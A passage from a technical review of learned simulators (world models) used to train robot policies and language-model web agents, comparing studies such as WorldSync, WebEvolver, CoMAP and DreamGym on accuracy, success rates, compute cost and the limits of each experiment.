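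These faults can be especially harmful in a procedure like VLAW's. If the reward model accepts a video of a successful pour, the policy learns to repeat actions that in reality left the cup on the table. In the next round, the worse policy may move even further from the expert recordings, into situations where the simulator is less accurate. This explanation fits the steep fall in the second round, but the experiment doesn't prove it. VLAW's success on a real robot shows that the collapse isn't inevitable. The two studies differed in policy, task and environment, and Chen and colleagues didn't test which difference mattered.

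They did measure how well simulators follow commands more generally. Their test contains 1,750 action sequences from 50 tasks. These include expert actions in their original situation, expert actions from a different starting position, slightly altered expert actions, actions chosen by a trained policy, and actions sampled broadly from everything the robot can do. RoboTwin supplies the true outcome of every sequence. A separate network estimates the gripper's path from the true and predicted videos, with an average position error of about 3 millimetres on the true ones.

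Chen and colleagues tested six video models trained on expert data, and all six did worse on non-expert actions. The average difference between true and predicted paths, a measure that combines position and rotation, rose by 0.010 to 0.035 metres. The share of videos with a visible breakdown, such as a blurred or vanishing arm, rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Testing only on expert actions would have missed much of this error.

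### A remedy for ignored actions

The remedy, called WorldSync, has three parts. The simulator first trains on a much broader range of actions, most of them performed in RoboTwin, along with a small number of real demonstrations of the target task. During training, an added network also has to predict the robot's movement from the video model's internal values, which pushes those values to represent what the actions do. Finally, the simulator trains on pairs of recordings that begin identically but continue with different actions. If $x^A$ and $x^B$ are the compressed videos that follow actions $A$ and $B$, and $\hat\Delta$ is the difference the simulator predicts between them, this part of the training minimises

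$$\big\lVert \hat\Delta-(x^B-x^A)\big\rVert^2.$$

A simulator that shows the cup rising whatever the robot does predicts no difference between two actions, so it gets a large penalty whenever one action lifts the cup and the other misses it.

In a test on ten tasks, the broader data reduced the path error from 0.031 to 0.020, and the two added training objectives reduced it to 0.014. Broader data also lowered the error of all six existing models. One of them, Cosmos-Predict2.5, then followed the commanded path more closely than WorldSync did, although it produced broken images more often. Much of the improvement therefore comes from broader coverage, which agrees with the earlier evidence for varying the actions around competent behaviour.

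Chen and colleagues then returned to the loop with stricter selection of imagined rollouts. Each rollout had to show progress on the task and pass a check comparing its visible motion with the commanded motion. On the task with the cup and the bin, the two filters kept 553 of WorldSync's 3,000 imagined rollouts in the first round and 365 in the second. Success rose from 52% to 65% over two rounds with WorldSync, and to 57% with the expert-trained Ctrl-World and the same filters.

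They also ran the loop on four tasks with three kinds of real robot. Each success rate below comes from 25 trials.

| Task | Rounds | Starting policy | With Ctrl-World | With WorldSync |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 2 | 48% | 56% | 68% |
| Packing a box | 1 | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Placing bread | 1 | 76% | 84% | 96% |
| Collecting pens | 1 | 72% | 64% | 88% |

Individual differences between the simulators are only three to six trials. In total, the policies succeeded in 59 of 100 trials at the start, 61 with Ctrl-World and 78 with WorldSync. The loop therefore barely improved the policies with Ctrl-World, which was originally trained only on expert actions, even though it also received new rollouts from the policy. A small amount of on-policy data may not be enough to correct a simulator's strong bias towards success.

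The Ctrl-World version had not trained on the broader data, so the comparison with WorldSync changes the data, the network and the training objectives at once. The experiment also had no policy trained on the new real rollouts without any imagined ones, so the results show that WorldSync's rollouts were more useful than Ctrl-World's, but not whether they helped the policy or only harmed it less than Ctrl-World's did.

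### Robot time, human work and computing power

All of these runs were too short to show whether the loop settles on a good policy, levels off at a mediocre one or begins to deteriorate. Guo and colleagues ran two rounds, and Chen and colleagues ran one or two. The loop in *Rollback* wasn't divided into rounds, but its success rate in ball tossing was still rising when training stopped, from 33% after six hours to 40% after eight. Runs this short also can't confirm or refute the convergence theorems, which concern many rounds.

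The tasks were also few and fairly contained. VLAW trained one policy for all five of its categories, while *Rollback* trained a separate policy for each of its three tasks. Both tested the robot on the same tasks for which they had collected data. The results provide little evidence of how a robot would handle new objects in an unfamiliar kitchen, where the simulator would have more coverage gaps.

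People still did much of the work. In VLAW, someone had to reset the scene before each of the 500 real rollouts and record the outcome. Chen and colleagues collected between 200 and 500 demonstrations for each real task before the loop began. Imagined rollouts reduce the number of resets, but someone still has to prepare and judge the real trials. None of these studies shows a robot improving unattended over a long period.

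The loop saves robot time but requires more computing. In *Rollback*, it used 48 Nvidia H200 chips for about eight hours per task, or about 384 chip-hours, on top of the initial training of the simulator and the policy. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the video model trained for about seven days on 16 H100 chips and then for three more days on eight, a total of over 3,200 chip-hours, although the seven-day stage covers more than one task. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method shifts the main burden of robot learning from physical interaction to computation.

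Developers need to know whether the same money and working time would have achieved more on real trials. The comparisons with real-data methods in VLAW and *Rollback* hold the number of rollouts or the hours of training roughly equal, which is fair if robot time is the only scarce resource. They don't give the real-data method extra robots or operators to match the cost of building and running a simulator. The closest estimate is VLAW's, that the simulator saved about 250 rollouts, which a laboratory could collect in a few working days. For five tasks, collecting more real data might have been cheaper. A simulator is easier to justify if it serves many tasks, or if a failed trial would damage the robot or its surroundings.

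## Does the loop work for language-model agents in software?

Researchers have tested the loop less with language-model agents than with robots. In two studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers refitted a simulator on an agent's new experience, and the agent then outperformed most competitors. But they ran only two or three rounds, and neither study measured how much of the improvement came from refitting. Several related systems train their simulator only once, so their results don't test the loop.

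### How a language model imitates software

A language-model agent reads the current screen as text and writes an action, such as a click or a command. A second language model can serve as the simulator. It reads the same text and the action, then writes what the agent would see next, such as a web page or the output of a command or tool. Web pages usually take the form of an accessibility tree, a structured list of the page's text, links and buttons. If the agent types "running shoes" into a shop's search box, the simulator writes a results page with products and prices, and the agent chooses its next action from that page.

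The simplest method is to prompt an existing language model to predict the result. Developers can also fine-tune it on recorded steps by maximum likelihood, the method Ross and Bagnell use to fit their simulators.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such simulators, reports a single-step accuracy of about 99% in two text-based environments with household and science tasks. Simulators of these closed environments stopped improving after about 20,000 recorded runs. A simulator of an online shop was still improving with more data at 70,000 runs, and one of a tool-use environment at 160,000. Web pages are also difficult to simulate because they can run to thousands of words while a click changes only a few elements, so some simulators predict only the changes.

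### Cheap resets and irreversible actions

Developers can reset a local copy of a website or a command line without any physical work. Some environments can also return to any earlier state, so the agent can try two actions from the same point. A live website can't be reset this way, because reloading the page doesn't cancel an order or recall a sent message. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of deleting an item on a real website, and adds that most environments have no reliable way to reset.

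Yang proposes using a learned simulator as a sandbox, a safe copy of the computer and the internet in which an agent can make irreversible mistakes. But the simulator needs examples of irreversible actions. If the agent has to stop before the "Pay now" button in every real trial, its recordings never include what happens after payment, and more rounds of data collection don't add it. Developers could record payments on a test copy of the shop or use logs of customers' purchases. Without such data, the simulator's prediction of what happens after payment depends on what the language model has learned about other shops.

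Live sites also change, which makes old recordings inaccurate. Even on an unchanged site, the next page may depend on stock levels or account details that the current page doesn't show, so the simulator has to make them up.

### Gaps that look like ordinary pages

Model exploitation may leave no visible fault when a language model simulates software, because the model writes well-formed pages even in a coverage gap. A robot's video simulator, by contrast, may show a blurred arm or a vanishing gripper. Suppose a shop refuses returns after 14 days, but the recordings contain no late returns. The simulator may respond to a late return with "Your return has been accepted", as it would for many other shops. If another language model judges the run from these pages, it will probably count the run as a success, and training will reinforce the agent's actions.

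A simulator can correctly guess the result of an action that its training data didn't cover. In *WebEvolver*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a simulator that correctly listed the options in GitHub's "sort by" menu, although its fine-tuning data included no clicks on that menu. They attribute this to the underlying language model's general knowledge. For an obscure site, the same simulator could list equally plausible options that don't exist. Several simulators fine-tuned from one language model would probably make the same mistake, so ensemble disagreement might not reveal it.

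Fang and colleagues consider invented pages mostly harmless in training, because the agent has to learn which actions to take, not how to predict pages perfectly. They suggest that the inventions may also add useful variety. This is reasonable for a made-up news headline, since an agent can still use it to learn how to open an article. It is less convincing when the invented detail determines which action is right or whether the task has succeeded. Li and colleagues describe predictions that closely resemble the real page but leave out the product the agent is looking for. The omission would barely lower an overall similarity score, but it would change what the agent chooses to do.

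The survey uses the term "hallucination drift" for the growing gap between simulator and reality as an agent explores states outside the training data. One remedy is to store the simulated environment's facts in a database, so that every tool call must read or change an actual record. But someone then has to specify how the environment works, which is difficult for an arbitrary website.

### WebEvolver: two rounds on live websites

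Fang and colleagues ran their agent on live websites, including GitHub, Google Maps and the BBC. The agent and the simulator both started as Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In each round the agent attempted a set of 1,516 tasks, and Llama 3.3 judged which attempts had succeeded. The researchers fine-tuned the agent on the successful attempts and trained the simulator to predict the pages in them.

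After two rounds, the simulator replaced the web. The first-round agent practised in it on tasks that had failed on the real sites, taking up to seven steps per attempt. The researchers then trained the final agent on the successful imagined runs and the real successes from the first round. They fitted the simulator twice but trained the agent on imagined runs only once.

The table gives success rates on two sets of test tasks, WebVoyager and Mind2Web-Live, as judged by another language model, GPT-4o.

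| Agent | WebVoyager (473 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (53 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.0% | 18.9% |
| Real runs, one round | 38.7% | 15.1% |
| Real runs, two rounds | 38.2% | 17.0% |
| Real runs, three rounds | 38.7% | 17.0% |
| Synthetic runs made without a simulator | 39.0% | 18.9% |
| Real and simulated runs | 42.5% | 22.6% |

Training on real runs alone stopped helping after one round, and adding simulated runs raised success on WebVoyager by almost four percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 10%. The difference is about 18 tasks out of 473, only slightly more than the standard error if the two sets of results are independent. On Mind2Web-Live, the agent trained with simulated runs completed three more tasks than the agent trained on three rounds of real runs. The change from the first-round agent also varied widely between sites. Success rose from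 21% to 53% on Cambridge Dictionary but fell from 39% to 27% on GitHub. Each of these sites had only about 40 tasks, so some of this variation may be chance.

Refitting improved the simulator's next-page predictions, raising GPT-4o's overall rating of them from 51% to 73%. The rating for predictions three steps ahead stayed at about 45%. Imagined runs could last seven steps, so the agent probably did much of its practice on quite inaccurate pages. The agent still improved, which gives some support to the view that such pages can be useful. But the researchers didn't train an agent with the first simulator for comparison, so the effect of refitting on the agent is unknown.

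When an agent practices in the simulator on a task it failed on the real web and then succeeds, it may have found a better method, or the simulator may have invented a page that makes the task easier. Replaying some of these successes on the real sites would help show which happened.

The simulator can also help the agent choose actions during a task. At each step, the agent proposed up to three actions, the simulator predicted what would follow, and GPT-4o scored the predicted outcomes. Looking one step ahead raised success on WebVoyager to 46.2%, and looking two steps ahead raised it to 51.4%. The same agent reached 44.6% with WebDreamer, a method in which GPT-4o both predicted the pages and scored them. The simulator fitted to real runs therefore did better than a prompted one, although the advantage was small when looking only one step ahead.

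### CoMAP: three rounds in text environments

*CoMAP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the simulator only to inform the agent's choice of action. The agent drafts an action, the simulator predicts the next state, and the agent either keeps the draft or revises it. The agent and the simulator both learn first from a starting dataset. Over three rounds, the simulator then trains on the real transitions that the agent's actions produce, and the agent learns when to revise. The four environments are software benchmarks, not live services, and cover household tasks, science experiments, online shopping and tool use.

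To measure the simulator's accuracy, Liu and colleagues compare only the facts that an action changes. Precision is the share of predicted changes that really occur, recall is the share of real changes that the simulator predicts, and the score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Suppose adding shoes to a basket changes the item count and the total price. A simulator that predicts the new count correctly but gets the price wrong has precision and recall of one half, so it scores 50%. A simulator that copied the old page would score zero, however much of the text stayed the same.

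With a language model of four billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning scored 44.9% on average, training on the agent's own transitions scored 76.0%, and the full method scored 85.4%. The full method adds a teacher, a slowly changing copy of the simulator that receives the real next state during training and gives the simulator more detailed guidance on each word. Freezing the simulator after its initial training lowered the score on the household tasks by 26.9% with this model and by 29.1% with a model twice the size. This is good evidence that refitting helps a simulator stay accurate as the agent changes. However, most of the improvement came early, and accuracy then stayed fairly stable while the agent continued to improve.

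With the smaller model, CoMAP's agent succeeded in 60.2% of tasks on average, compared with 51.5% for the best alternative. With the larger model, the figures were 72.1% and 69.5%. The alternative also uses a learned simulator but doesn't keep refitting it. Because the two methods differ in other ways too, this comparison can't isolate the benefit of refitting. The test with the frozen simulator could have isolated it, but its reported results cover only prediction accuracy, not the agent's success.

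The paper also does not directly compare its agent with one that learns from the same real interaction without a simulator. In the closest test, removing the predicted state from the agent's input lowered success on the household tasks by 9.8% with the smaller model and 24.1% with the larger one. The predictions were therefore useful, but the advice could also do harm. The paper's figures on this harm contain an error for the shopping tasks, because they imply that the agent turned 9% of the drafts that would have succeeded into failures while revising only 7% of them.

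CoMAP looks only one step ahead because errors accumulate quickly. In the science environment, the simulator's score fell from 86.1% for one step to 32.4% for ten, and the agent's success rate fell from 51.6% to 24.8%. The agent sees the real result after each action, which keeps errors from building up, but one bad prediction can still lead it to take an irreversible action.

Another reason the method isn't ready for live accounts is that its initial training returns the environment to an earlier state and compares the agent's draft with an expert's action from there. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that live websites where actions can't be undone would need a version that learns from ordinary logs, and leave that to future work.

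### Simulators without new real experience

The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) groups *WebEvolver* and *CoMAP* with two other systems as work on simulators that develop together with agents. One of these, *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026), trains the agent to predict the next observation as an extra task, but the agent has no separate simulator in which to practise. The other, *DynaWeb* (2026), trains a web agent on a mixture of imagined runs and existing expert recordings, without visiting the live web, and doesn't test whether new real experience improves the simulator.

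In DreamGym, the remaining system, Chen and colleagues fine-tune the simulator once on existing recordings. Before generating the next state and reward, the simulator retrieves similar runs from a store and generates written reasoning about the action's effect. The store grows during training, but the new runs come from the simulator itself. The simulator could therefore retrieve a page it made up earlier and base another made-up page on it.

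The results show how useful a simulator can be without further refitting. The table gives success rates for an agent based on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Environment | 80,000 real steps | Simulator only | Simulator, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 65.0% | 63.9% | 75.0% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 70.9% | 66.3% | 75.9% |
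| WebArena-Lite (web tasks) | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.7% |

In the first two environments, training only in the simulator gave results close to those from training on 80,000 real steps, and a short period of further training in the real environment then raised success above that level. The simulator-only agent still depended indirectly on real data, because the simulator had learned from real recordings. For the web tasks, the paper's text claims success rates above 30%, but its results for agents trained only in the simulator range from 9.1% to 14.5% across all models and algorithms.

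The final 5,000 real steps trained only the agent. Testing the loop would also have required refitting the simulator on those steps, retraining the agent in it, and comparing the result with an agent trained directly on the same real steps.
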